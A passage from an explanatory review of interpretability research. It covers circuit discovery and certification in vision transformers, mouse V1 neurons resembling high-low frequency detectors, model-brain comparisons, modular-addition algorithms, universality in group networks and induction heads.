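Other methods also point to a partly separate route for text. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traced how CLIP and DINO, a transformer trained on images without labels or captions, respond to icons. It found a different route for icons that contained words than for purely pictorial ones. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) presents a method for identifying attention heads that process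 text and reducing their influence. The agreement between methods makes the route more credible, but researchers can find and block it without knowing how the network recognises a letter.

### Reading concepts from a transcoder

Whole heads and MLPs are poor units for explanation because each can serve many purposes. A transcoder divides an MLP's work into smaller parts. It takes the MLP's input and predicts its output, using only a few active features from a large dictionary, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives. The transcoder therefore approximates the MLP's computation with features that people may be able to interpret.

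Chen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. If xˡ is the input to the MLP in layer l, the transcoder computes

zˡ = φ(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec^{k→l} zᵏ

The first line turns the input into a list of feature activations zˡ, and φ keeps most of them at zero. The second line predicts the MLP's output by adding up the contributions of features from this layer and all earlier ones. Training reduces the difference between ŷˡ and the real output.

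After training, each feature t has an encoder vector, which determines the inputs that activate it. Each earlier feature s has decoder vectors, which determine what it adds to the residual stream. The strength of the connection between them is

w(s → t) = (Σ_l d_{s,l}) · e_t

where d_{s,l} is what s adds in layer l, e_t is the encoder vector of t, and the sum runs over the layers between them. For example, if s adds (2, 1) in total and t has the encoder vector (3, −1), the strength is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5.

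These weights can be misleading because many features share the residual stream, so two features may have a large weight between them but never be active together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the proportion of cases in which both features are active. In another invented example, a weight of 5 between features that are active together in 0.1% of cases becomes 0.005, while a weight of 2 between features that are active together in 10% becomes 0.2. The resulting circuit depends on the images used to measure these proportions as well as on the weights, although the work's title refers only to knowledge "in the weights".

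To check that the connections matter, the researchers set the ten most important earlier concepts for each of 50 random ImageNet classes to their average activation. They did this for CLIP, DINO and a transformer trained on labels. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Concepts ablated | CLIP | DINO | Label-trained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random concepts | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
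| Top ten by weight and co-activation | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Top ten by weight only | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by co-activation only | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The concepts chosen by the combined score were the most influential in all three networks. Random concepts are an easy comparison, since many of them may hardly be active in pictures of the class. Concepts chosen by co-activation alone are a harder comparison, but ablating them still did much less damage than ablating those chosen by the combined score in CLIP and the label-trained transformer. The evidence is weaker for DINO, whose accuracy fell by 14 points. CLIP's fell by 38, though even random ablation changed its accuracy by 6 points.

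The concepts often seem to build on one another. In Chen and colleagues' example of a school bus, CLIP's circuit goes from colours and grids to wheels and windows, and then to vehicles. Ding and colleagues, who trained a separate transcoder for each layer, found colours and simple shapes early in the network, objects later, and abstract concepts such as anger last. For instance, an angry icon might contain a face and flames.

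The labels in the second study may make the features look clearer than they are. An automatic procedure labelled each feature using only words for things present in the current image. A feature that responded to both red areas and circles would be called "red" whenever the image contained no circle.

Neither kind of circuit describes how the parts must be arranged. Chen and colleagues combine each feature's activations across all patches, and Ding and colleagues average them, so a connection from "wheels" to "school bus" is the same whether the wheels are below the windows or above them. In a transformer, attention heads have to combine such parts, but transcoders approximate only the MLPs. These circuits show which concepts contribute to an answer, but they do not pass the test of composition that InceptionV1's car detector passed.

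### Several circuits for the same class

Repeated searches for a circuit also give different results. Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD repeatedly on the same network and class, with a different sample of photographs each time. The resulting circuits had Jaccard overlaps of only 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits with 150 edges each have an overlap of 0.67 if they share 120 of them.

The circuits had a stable core, with 34.5% of edges appearing in at least 90% of runs. Edges from attention heads were less stable than others. Żukowska and colleagues suggest that the network contains redundant pathways, so several overlapping circuits can perform the same task.

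Redundancy can mislead an edge-by-edge search. Suppose that a component responds to a signal from either of two earlier components, A or B, and that both are active for zebras. If the search tests the edge from A first, it removes that edge because B is enough, and then has to keep the edge from B. It may keep the edge from A instead if it tests B first or uses photographs in which B's signal is slightly weaker. Both circuits are faithful, but they share no edges, and neither shows that the network computes A OR B.

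Redundancy is probably not the only cause of the variation. The overlap increased steadily as the researchers used more photographs, from 8 to 128, so some of the variation must come from small samples. They also note that removing a different edge early in the search can lead to further differences later.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual standards could single out one explanation even with an exhaustive search. They trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs. They then used a program to try every possible circuit and found 85 that gave the right answer every time when run alone.

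The next step was to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. XOR has several equivalent formulas, including

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

Each circuit had, on average, about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of one small network. Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that behaved like their intermediate variables. Both algorithms passed the causal tests perfectly, and together they had 159 possible locations in the network.

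Some of these explanations may differ only by an unnecessary connection, but choosing the simplest one didn't solve the problem. Larger networks had more circuit explanations, with the median rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic functions reduced the number, at least up to four functions, presumably because the network had fewer spare neurons for each function.

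These networks are far simpler than a vision transformer, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so the data rule out few explanations. The evidence for the curve detectors in InceptionV1 rules out many more, because it includes thousands of drawings, graded responses and the weights. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who believes the problem disappears in larger networks has to show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

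They also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Several explanations may work equally well for predicting or controlling a network. Having several is more of a concern for an inspector who wants to know what the network will do in an untested situation, because explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on a new one.

### Different edges, same mechanism

Different circuits can perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on five language models, using the same kind of edge-by-edge search as Vi-CD. When a sequence was repeated in the text, the models had to copy the word that had followed it earlier. The researchers varied how common the words were in the models' training data and ran each search three times, which gave 75 circuits.

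The circuits looked specialised for common or rare words when compared by their edges. Average overlaps ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, and circuits from the same frequency range overlapped slightly more than circuits from different ranges. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches for the same range.

The circuits nevertheless did almost the same job. Testing a circuit on data from another search in the same frequency range changed its accuracy by less than 2%. Edges that appeared in the circuits for only one range were 81% to 97% as helpful in the others. In the four larger models, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy gap between a minimal shared core and the full circuit. The components in this core matched a copying mechanism that earlier researchers had identified.

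Such results could also mean that the tests were too weak to detect a real difference. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. Direct ablation showed that six of these networks used different components for each rule, and the tests detected the difference.

These findings suggest that edges that recur across many Vi-CD searches are more likely to be essential than edges that appear only once. Running each circuit on the photographs used to find the others would show whether the circuits are interchangeable.

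Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits makes them look more faithful than they are. The test keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. In the largest model, this looser test raised the accuracy of the minimal core by 85 percentage points. Vi-CD uses a stricter test, in which only the selected connections carry clean activations.

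### What Certified Circuits guarantees

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to remove the unstable parts of a circuit with a method that can be added to any existing circuit search. For vision, they mostly applied it to ResNets, which are convolutional networks with shortcut connections, and searched for neurons rather than edges.

They start with 50 photographs of a class and delete each with probability 0.6, which leaves about 20. They run the search on the remaining photographs and repeat the process 1,000 times with different deletions. A neuron enters the certified circuit only if the results show, with high statistical confidence, that more than 95% of such searches would select it. They certify a neuron as outside the circuit if more than 95% would reject it, and leave out the remaining neurons as undecided.

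This procedure mathematically guarantees that a neuron selected more than 95% of the time will still be selected in a majority of cases if one photograph is replaced. The random deletions remove that photograph in 60% of cases, so replacing it can affect the search in at most 40%. The neuron will therefore still be selected more than 55% of the time.

With r changes, all the affected photographs are absent with probability pʳ, where p is the probability of deletion. For a threshold τ, the majority is safe as long as

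τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5

which gives a maximum of

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the guarantee covers one change, because two could lower the figure from 95% to 31%. The main results for vision are therefore guaranteed against adding, removing or replacing only one photograph out of 50. Larger sets allow stronger guarantees. With 1,000 photographs per class, the method can cover 59 changes and still produce more accurate circuits than the ordinary search.

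The proof rules out only a reversal of the majority vote, which is slightly less than the theorem states. Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as unchanged, but the share of searches that select a neuron could fall from 95% to 55% after a change. A new analysis could then class the neuron as undecided, even though most searches still selected it.

The circuits were very stable when the researchers repeated the analysis with 40 random seeds for each of 100 classes, with a mean overlap of 0.973. Even in the ten least stable classes, every pair overlapped by at least 0.95. The seeds changed which photographs the procedure deleted, but the researchers did not retrain the network. The result therefore does not show that another training run would produce the same circuit, and retrained networks can solve a task in different ways.

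This method's figure of 0.973 also can't be compared directly with Vi-CD's 0.6 to 0.8 to judge which is more stable and by how much. Vi-CD's repeated searches used different samples of photographs, while this method's used random subsets of one collection. Each certified circuit also combines 1,000 searches, and averaging that many results would make almost any procedure more consistent.

Certification can remove misleading cues. For digital watches, the undecided neurons mostly responded to hands and wrists, while the certified ones responded to watch faces and dials. But the method removes cues because they vary between photographs, not because they are irrelevant, so neurons that respond to wrists could be certified if almost every photograph of a watch also showed a wrist.

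The reported accuracies also need careful interpretation, because a circuit that classifies images correctly where the full network fails has not preserved the network's behaviour. In a ResNet-101, the certified circuits labelled 95% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 78% for the full network. On photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers, the circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%.

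The likely explanation is that the test, like Vi-CD's, gives each circuit only photographs of its own class. Removing neurons that support other answers makes the circuit more likely to give the expected one. The circuit may still contain the right evidence for a watch, but we can learn little from its accuracy about how the full network weighs that evidence against the alternatives. In a vision transformer, the accuracy of certified circuits was within about 2 percentage points of that of ordinary ones.

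### From a faithful subgraph to an algorithm

Méloux and colleagues divide an explanation into where in the network a computation takes place and what algorithm it follows. Vi-CD and Certified Circuits mainly locate the computation. Their circuits can be faithful and stable even if no one knows what the selected components do.

The number of edges can also make a circuit seem simpler than it is. A standard transformer of the size studied here has about 4.7 million weights in each MLP, and a circuit with an edge to an MLP treats all of that MLP's computation as a single unexplained step. The network has only 156 heads and MLPs, so a circuit with 200 edges could in principle include all of them.

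The curve circuit in InceptionV1 has many more connections than that, but researchers understood it well enough to rebuild it by hand. A list of which heads send information to which MLPs is not enough to build a zebra detector.

Steering shows that some of these circuits are useful for controlling the network. It also passes part of the editing test, because blocking the circuit for written words mainly affects pictures that contain writing. Researchers would need to know how the network represents letters and combines them into words to predict more specific effects, such as which misspellings would still fool it.

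The closest result to the InceptionV1 work is the earlier finding that line detectors combine into curve detectors in a vision transformer. A comparable explanation of how a vision transformer recognises a school bus would have to include the attention heads. It would show how they combine information about wheels and windows from the right patches, and predict how the network's output would change if the wheels were above the windows.

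## Do the same features occur in animal brains?

If artificial networks learn similar features because those features are useful for seeing, animals may have them too. In 2020, Olah and colleagues suggested looking in brains for a feature that was discovered in an artificial network and was previously unknown to neuroscience. Finding it there, they wrote, would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, might be such a feature.

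Curve detectors could not provide this test, because neuroscientists already knew of similar cells. V4, an area midway through the primate visual system, has neurons that respond to curved outlines. *Contour curvature as an invariant code for objects in visual area V4* (El-Shamayleh and Pasupathy, 2016) is one study of them. The "artiphysiology" experiment of 2018 found V4-like responses in a deep network. This parallel supports the idea of shared features, but it does not confirm a prediction.

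Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* that researchers in earlier studies of this kind chose images based on strong assumptions about what neurons respond to. In their own study of mice, they used an automatic search instead and found neurons that resemble the 2020 candidate.

### Searching for images that excite a living neuron

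The study examined V1, the primary visual cortex, where the cortex first processes signals from the eyes. Textbooks describe two main types of V1 neuron. Simple cells respond to an edge at a certain angle and position, while complex cells respond to an edge at a certain angle but tolerate small shifts. To look for other types, the researchers worked in four steps:

1. They showed awake mice 5,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs and recorded thousands of V1 neurons with a microscope that detects calcium, a sign of neural activity.
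2. Overnight, they trained small convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. On photographs held back from training, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71 after a correction for noise.
3. They used these networks to generate the image that should excite each neuron most, much as in feature visualisation. They then generated 20 varied images that should excite it almost as much.
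4. They showed the images to the same neurons in the same mice.

The search for varied images minimised

L = (1/20) Σᵢ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r_best, 0) − λ · min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

where rᵢ is the predicted response to image Iᵢ, r_best is the predicted response to the best image, and d is the distance between two images in pixels. The first term penalises any image that falls below 85% of the best response. The second rewards a large distance between the two most similar images, and λ sets its importance. Whatever differs among the finished images is something the neuron largely ignores.

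The researchers first tried the method on simulated cells. For a simple cell, the 20 images were nearly identical. For a complex cell, the images showed stripes at the same angle but in different positions, as expected.

### A receptive field in two parts

For many mouse neurons, the images varied in one part of the receptive field (the region of the visual field that affects the neuron) and stayed the same in the other. The variable part contained different crops of one texture, and shifting that texture had little effect on the neuron's response. In the fixed part, the response depended on a particular pattern being in a particular place. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance.

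They tested the description by building new images from it:

image = m_V · T + m_F · (best image)

T is a texture that shifts at random from image to image. The masks m_V and m_F select the variable part and the fixed part. The table shows how strongly living neurons responded to these and other images.

| Images shown | Average response | Relative to |
|---|---|---|
| 20 varied images | 75% | Best image |
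| Best image with the fixed part masked | 74% | Best image |
| Best image with the variable part masked | 33% | Best image |
| Images built from the two-part description | 86% | Varied images |
| Shifting texture over the whole receptive field | 31% | Varied images |
| Best image with random changes | 55% | Varied images |
| Natural patches similar to the best image | 63% | Varied images |

The two-part images excited the neurons far more than a single texture did, so these neurons are not simply texture detectors. The images in the last two rows had more pixels in common with the best image than the varied images did, yet they excited the neurons less. The neurons therefore tolerate particular changes rather than any small change.

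For much of this testing, the researchers chose neurons with a high tolerance of variation, but a random selection of reliable neurons gave similar results. Tolerance varied continuously across the neurons, with simulated simple and complex cells at the two extremes, so the highly tolerant neurons did not form a separate class.

### Fine texture, coarse pattern and the edges of birds

The two parts also differed in spatial frequency. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons from six mice, about 77% preferred finer detail in the variable part than in the fixed part, and about 5% preferred the reverse.

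Such a neuron could help find the edge of a textured object. To explore this, Ding and colleagues ran more than a million crops of bird photographs through their predictive networks. For 51% of neurons, the crops with the highest predicted responses lined up the bird with the neuron's variable part and the background with its fixed part better than random crops did. For 5%, they lined up worse than random crops.

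They then replaced the birds and backgrounds with stripes. One set of images had uniform stripes. In three other sets of the same size, the stripes on either side of the bird's outline differed in angle, in frequency, or in both. The researchers found the crop with the highest predicted response for each neuron, and 99.1% of these crops came from a set with boundaries. Choosing a set at random would have given 75%. The stripes differed in frequency in 77.5% of these crops and in angle in 59.9%, compared with 50% by chance for each. Most simulated simple and complex cells responded more strongly to uniform stripes.

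These boundary results are predictions, because the researchers did not show the mice the birds or the striped images. Frequency also had only a weak effect in natural images. The median correlation between frequency and predicted response was 0.09 for the variable part and −0.14 for the fixed part, so frequency is only one of the things that affect these neurons.

### How closely do the neurons match high-low frequency detectors?

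Ding and colleagues write that the two-part structure "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors and may be a feature that brains and artificial networks share. The abstract of an earlier preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, also said that similar patterns strongly activate certain artificial units, and suggested that universal visual representations govern both kinds of system. The published abstract omits this, and the discussion compares descriptions of the two systems instead of their responses to the same images.

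The mouse neurons are more selective than InceptionV1's detectors, which respond to generic textures. The neurons' responses to the two-part images fell to 74% when the variable part contained a texture preferred by another neuron, and to 55% when the fixed part contained a random piece of a photograph. Ding and colleagues also tried a model with a shifting texture in both parts. That model, which seems closer to the InceptionV1 detector, described the mouse neurons less well.

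The proportions also differ greatly. High-low frequency detectors make up about 6% of the neurons in their layer of InceptionV1, whereas most of the sampled mouse neurons had the frequency preference. The mouse study used a looser criterion, under which a slight preference was enough, but the comparison suggests a widespread tendency in mice rather than a small family of specialised detectors.

The prediction was therefore partly successful. Biologists found neurons that combine fine detail on one side with coarse detail on the other and probably respond to boundaries. However, nobody had specified in advance how close a match would count as success. The prediction was also less surprising because psychologists had known since the 1980s that people use spatial frequency to separate objects from backgrounds and often see the finer region as the object.

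It is also unclear whether primates have such neurons. Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues report in *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice* that receptive fields in mouse V1 differ from the Gabor-like ones in primates. Ding and colleagues call for comparisons with other species.

### Did the predictive network create the pattern?

A convolutional network helped to find the images, so the two-part pattern might reflect the biases of such networks instead of the mouse brain. If so, it would be circular to treat the resemblance to InceptionV1 as evidence that the same features occur in both.

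The recordings from living mice are the best answer to this objection. In *How mice see* (2026), the University of Göttingen's press release about the study, Alexander Ecker, one of the researchers, says that the predicted images "are not fantasies of our AI model". If they were, the neurons would not be expected to respond to them so strongly. The method also gave the correct results for simulated simple and complex cells, so it does not impose a two-part structure on every cell. The images remained similar when the researchers changed the design of the predictive network or the search procedure.

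The recordings cannot show that the search found everything that excites a neuron. The search could find only images whose effects the predictive network had learned, so a very different image might excite the neuron just as strongly. Strongly exciting images are also rare in nature. Only 0.006% of 41 million patches from ImageNet photographs had a predicted response of at least 85% of the maximum. As with artificial neurons, the images that excite a biological neuron most may therefore be a poor guide to what it usually does.

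### Similar responses and unknown wiring

Similar responses do not show similar wiring, whether in brains or in artificial networks. A brain could respond like a high-low frequency detector without having the detector's pattern of excitation and inhibition. For example, it could use feedback from later areas, a type of connection that InceptionV1 lacks.

Ding and colleagues examined some real connections using MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from more than 75,000 mouse neurons with an electron microscopy map of their connections. They wanted to test a 1960s idea about how the brain builds tolerance to variation. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had proposed that complex cells add up signals from simple cells, much as the complex Gabor neurons in InceptionV1's second layer add up simpler filters.

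The researchers scored each neuron's tolerance on a scale where an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. Across 706 connected pairs, the receiving neuron scored 0.16 higher on average than the sending neuron. For pairs whose fibres passed close together without connecting, the difference was 0.14. The gap between connected and unconnected pairs is small, and all the connections came from 19 sending neurons, but the result fits the idea that tolerance increases from one neuron to the next.

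The analysis does not show whether fine and coarse inputs combine as they do in InceptionV1. It included only excitatory neurons, so it could not have detected the inhibition that the artificial circuit also needs. Ding and colleagues expect more complete maps to show how several inputs together produce a two-part receptive field.

### The untrained network that seemed to match the brain

Brains and artificial networks might also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to learning. Even before training, each neuron in a convolutional network responds to a small patch of the image, as neurons in V1 do. If this shared structure fully explained the resemblance, the resemblance would not be evidence that learning leads to the same features.

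Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, seemed to support this explanation. The study compared small convolutional networks with brain scans of three people who had looked at 720 photographs. For each pair of photographs, it calculated

dᵢⱼ = 1 − correlation(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where xᵢ is the list of activations for photograph i. It did the same for the scans, then measured how well the two sets of distances agreed in rank order. For V1, an untrained network scored 0.053 and a trained one 0.022.

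Leutenegger's later work undermined this result. The networks had learned from images 32 pixels wide, but the comparison used images 224 pixels wide. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026) found no difference between the trained and untrained networks at 32 pixels. It also found that the average brightness of each photograph alone scored 0.054, about as well as the untrained network.

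*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (Leutenegger, 2026) then traced the advantage mainly to a step in the analysis. Each small volume of the brain scan has its own average activity, and correlations can reflect these averages instead of the differences between photographs. Suppose three volumes have averages of 0, 10 and 20, and one photograph produces (1, 10, 19) and another (−1, 10, 21). The correlation between them is 1, so their distance is 0. Subtracting the averages leaves (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), whose correlation is −1, so their distance is 2, the largest possible.

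Removing the shared profile from the scans reduced the untrained network's advantage from 0.030 to 0.005. Of 28 versions of the analysis, 5 favoured the untrained network, 9 favoured the trained one and 14 were inconclusive. A different method, which predicts the activity of each volume from a weighted sum of network features, favoured the trained network in these scans and in a second dataset from eight people. Leutenegger has since added notes to the two earlier papers saying that their V1 results are not robust.

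The original result is therefore no longer good evidence that a network's design matters more than its training. But the correction provides little support for shared learned features either. With the weighted-sum method, simple measurements of brightness and contrast predicted V1 activity better than any network. Each volume of a scan also averages over many neurons, so these comparisons could not reveal individual neurons like those in the mouse study.

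Training did seem to help in LOC, a later area involved in recognising objects. The trained network scored 0.008 there and the untrained one −0.003, both very close to zero. The trained network still scored higher after the change in normalisation.

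## Do circuits in language, game-playing and arithmetic networks support the same conclusion?

Researchers can use networks trained on tasks other than vision to test whether training produces real algorithms and whether the same algorithms recur in different networks. Arithmetic provides the most exact test. Addition, unlike recognising a dog, has a complete mathematical definition, and researchers can retrain a small network on it hundreds of times and examine every weight.

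### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition starts again from zero when the total reaches a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, where 12 counts as 0, 10 + 5 = 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, and tested it on the rest. It quickly learned the training pairs but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

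The trained network places numbers on a circle and adds their angles:

1. It looks up cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number, a, and the same for the second number, b. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is called the frequency.
2. It combines these values to get the cosine and sine of the total angle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
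3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It does this for several frequencies at once and adds up the scores. The main network used five.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. The cosine of the total angle is 0.5 × (−0.87) − (−0.87) × 0.5 = 0, and the sine is (−0.87) × (−0.87) + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1. These values correspond to 90°, the position of 3. The table shows the scores for every answer, with a second frequency added.

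| Possible answer | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With one frequency, 2 and 4 score almost as high as the correct answer. The second frequency separates them from it.

A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs, and replacing the outputs with that sum reduced the network's error. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. This explanation covers the whole path from input to answer for every possible input, whereas the curve circuit in InceptionV1 ends several layers before the network outputs a label.

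### The pizza method

The clock method has to multiply one number's cosine by the other's. Attention can do this, but a ReLU layer can't do it directly. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was constant, on addition modulo 59. The constant-attention network also placed numbers on circles, but it seemed to use a different method, which the paper calls the pizza.

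The pizza method averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 5 is at 225° from the centre, and the midpoint between 1 and 2 is at 45°. Both pairs add up to 3, and both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. The network only has to identify that line, and it can treat the line's two directions alike by taking an absolute value. Two ReLUs are enough to compute an absolute value, as in InceptionV1's boundary detectors.

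This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. On the clock, 10 + 4 = 2 and 9 + 3 = 0, but both midpoints are at the centre, so nothing distinguishes the two sums. The formula for the score shows the same weakness:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is zero for opposite numbers. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are close enough that the factor is nearly zero. Using several circles helps because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle need not be on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%. For each circle on its own, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this network's outputs, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

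Changing the network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one method to the other. Some networks combined several imperfect versions of the pizza method, and others used no circles. So networks seemed to solve even this narrow task in several ways.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude, contrary to Zhong and colleagues, that the supposed clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm, and that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not occur naturally. They examined two of Zhong and colleagues' networks and trained hundreds more. In both designs, the first-layer neurons received the sum of a wave in *a* and a matching wave in *b*, as expected under the pizza method.

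Their closest comparison concerns the first layer, however, and the outputs of the two original networks differed. Zhong and colleagues scored each network from 0 to 1 on how little its output for the correct answer depended on the gap between the two numbers. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85. The networks may begin in the same way and then diverge. If so, whether they use one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the description is.

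### Weak and strong universality

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) introduced a distinction between strong and weak universality. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits form in all networks trained in similar ways. Weak universality means that the networks share underlying principles but implement them in partly arbitrary features and circuits.

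They tested both on groups, which are collections of operations that you can combine and undo. Modular addition is one example, and the 120 ways of rearranging five objects are another. The networks had to find the result of applying two operations in succession. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks turn each operation into a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiply the matrices. The clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. Each group has a short list of basic matrix families, called irreducible representations, which play the same role as the frequencies in modular addition.

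Chughtai and colleagues trained two network designs on seven mathematical groups, with four seeds for each combination, and trained one design with another 50 seeds on the group of rearrangements of five objects. All of the networks appeared to use the matrix algorithm, but changing the seed could change which representations a network learned, how many it learned and in what order. They took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

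*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) soon cast doubt even on the shared algorithm. It trained networks of the same design on the same task and found a different algorithm. The networks sorted rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that put object 5 first. Each group of neurons tested whether the result was in a particular set, and enough of these tests together identified a single rearrangement. Chughtai and colleagues had supported their account with ablations, so ablations did not settle which algorithm was right. Stander and colleagues wrote that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident in one's conclusions even in such a simple setting.

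Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed and that partly reconciles the two accounts. They also applied a stricter test, which was whether a program could use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every input. For the rearrangements of five objects, a program based on their explanation ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. The networks without this 95% guarantee may differ from the new explanation in ways that matter.

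McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) tried to unify the solutions at a higher level in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They started from the Chinese remainder theorem, by which remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. They argued that networks do something similar with looser sets, which they call approximate cosets. In the clock example, the frequency k = 1 favours 2, 3 and 4, while k = 5 favours 3, 8 and 10, so only 3 is in both sets.

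This account predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs will grow with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues confirmed the prediction for moduli of very different sizes, in transformers and simpler networks. But they tested only modular addition, and relied on Stander and colleagues' results to extend the idea to rearrangements. They could not explain why the number of frequencies is about half the modulus in networks with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, when deeper networks need only a few.

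The account covers both the clock and the pizza because it leaves out how the neurons carry out each step. This is a useful form of weak universality, but predicting a network's mistakes would still require those details, because only the pizza method has trouble with opposite numbers.

### How an induction head copies

The best-known circuit in language models continues a sequence that has appeared before. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Suppose that a text contains the name "Ada Lovelace" and later mentions "Ada" again:

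1. An attention head in an early layer, called a previous-token head, copies information from each token to the one after it. The position of "Lovelace" now records that "Ada" came before it.
2. When the model reaches the second "Ada", a head in a later layer searches for a position with that record. This is the induction head.
3. It finds "Lovelace" and makes that token a more likely prediction.

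This is an algorithm with an intermediate variable, the record of the preceding token. It depends on word order, because a tally of the words in the text would not show which one followed "Ada". The algorithm also applies to any name, including one that never appeared in training. It therefore passes the test of composition, which the transcoder circuits in vision transformers did not pass.

Trott notes that induction heads appear in models of various sizes, at similar relative depths and similar points in training. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) follows a model with only two layers of eight heads through training. The model's induction circuit consists of two previous-token heads in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. Wang and colleagues mapped how the model's heads responded to different patterns of text as training progressed. The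 maps developed in much the same way when they retrained the model with three other seeds. The maps also revealed a previously unnoticed structure involved in counting spaces.

Trott measured recurrence more systematically, but for previous-token heads alone. The experiment used nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models released for research, with between 14 million and 410 million parameters. For each head, Trott calculated the average share of attention that a token gives to the token before it:

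R = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ A(i, i − 1)

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence, A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the one before it, and the sum starts at the second token.

In all four model sizes, the strongest head's score rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. The score curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size, and at 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and ended with higher scores. The position of the heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in the third layer with some seeds and the fourth with others, and across sizes they tended only weakly towards the middle layers.

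These experiments did retrain networks, and their results fit weak universality well. However, Trott measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions. Trott also took the timing from whichever head scored highest, so it does not show that the surrounding circuits match. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges can do largely the same job, both for subject-verb agreement and for copying.

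### Arithmetic in large language models

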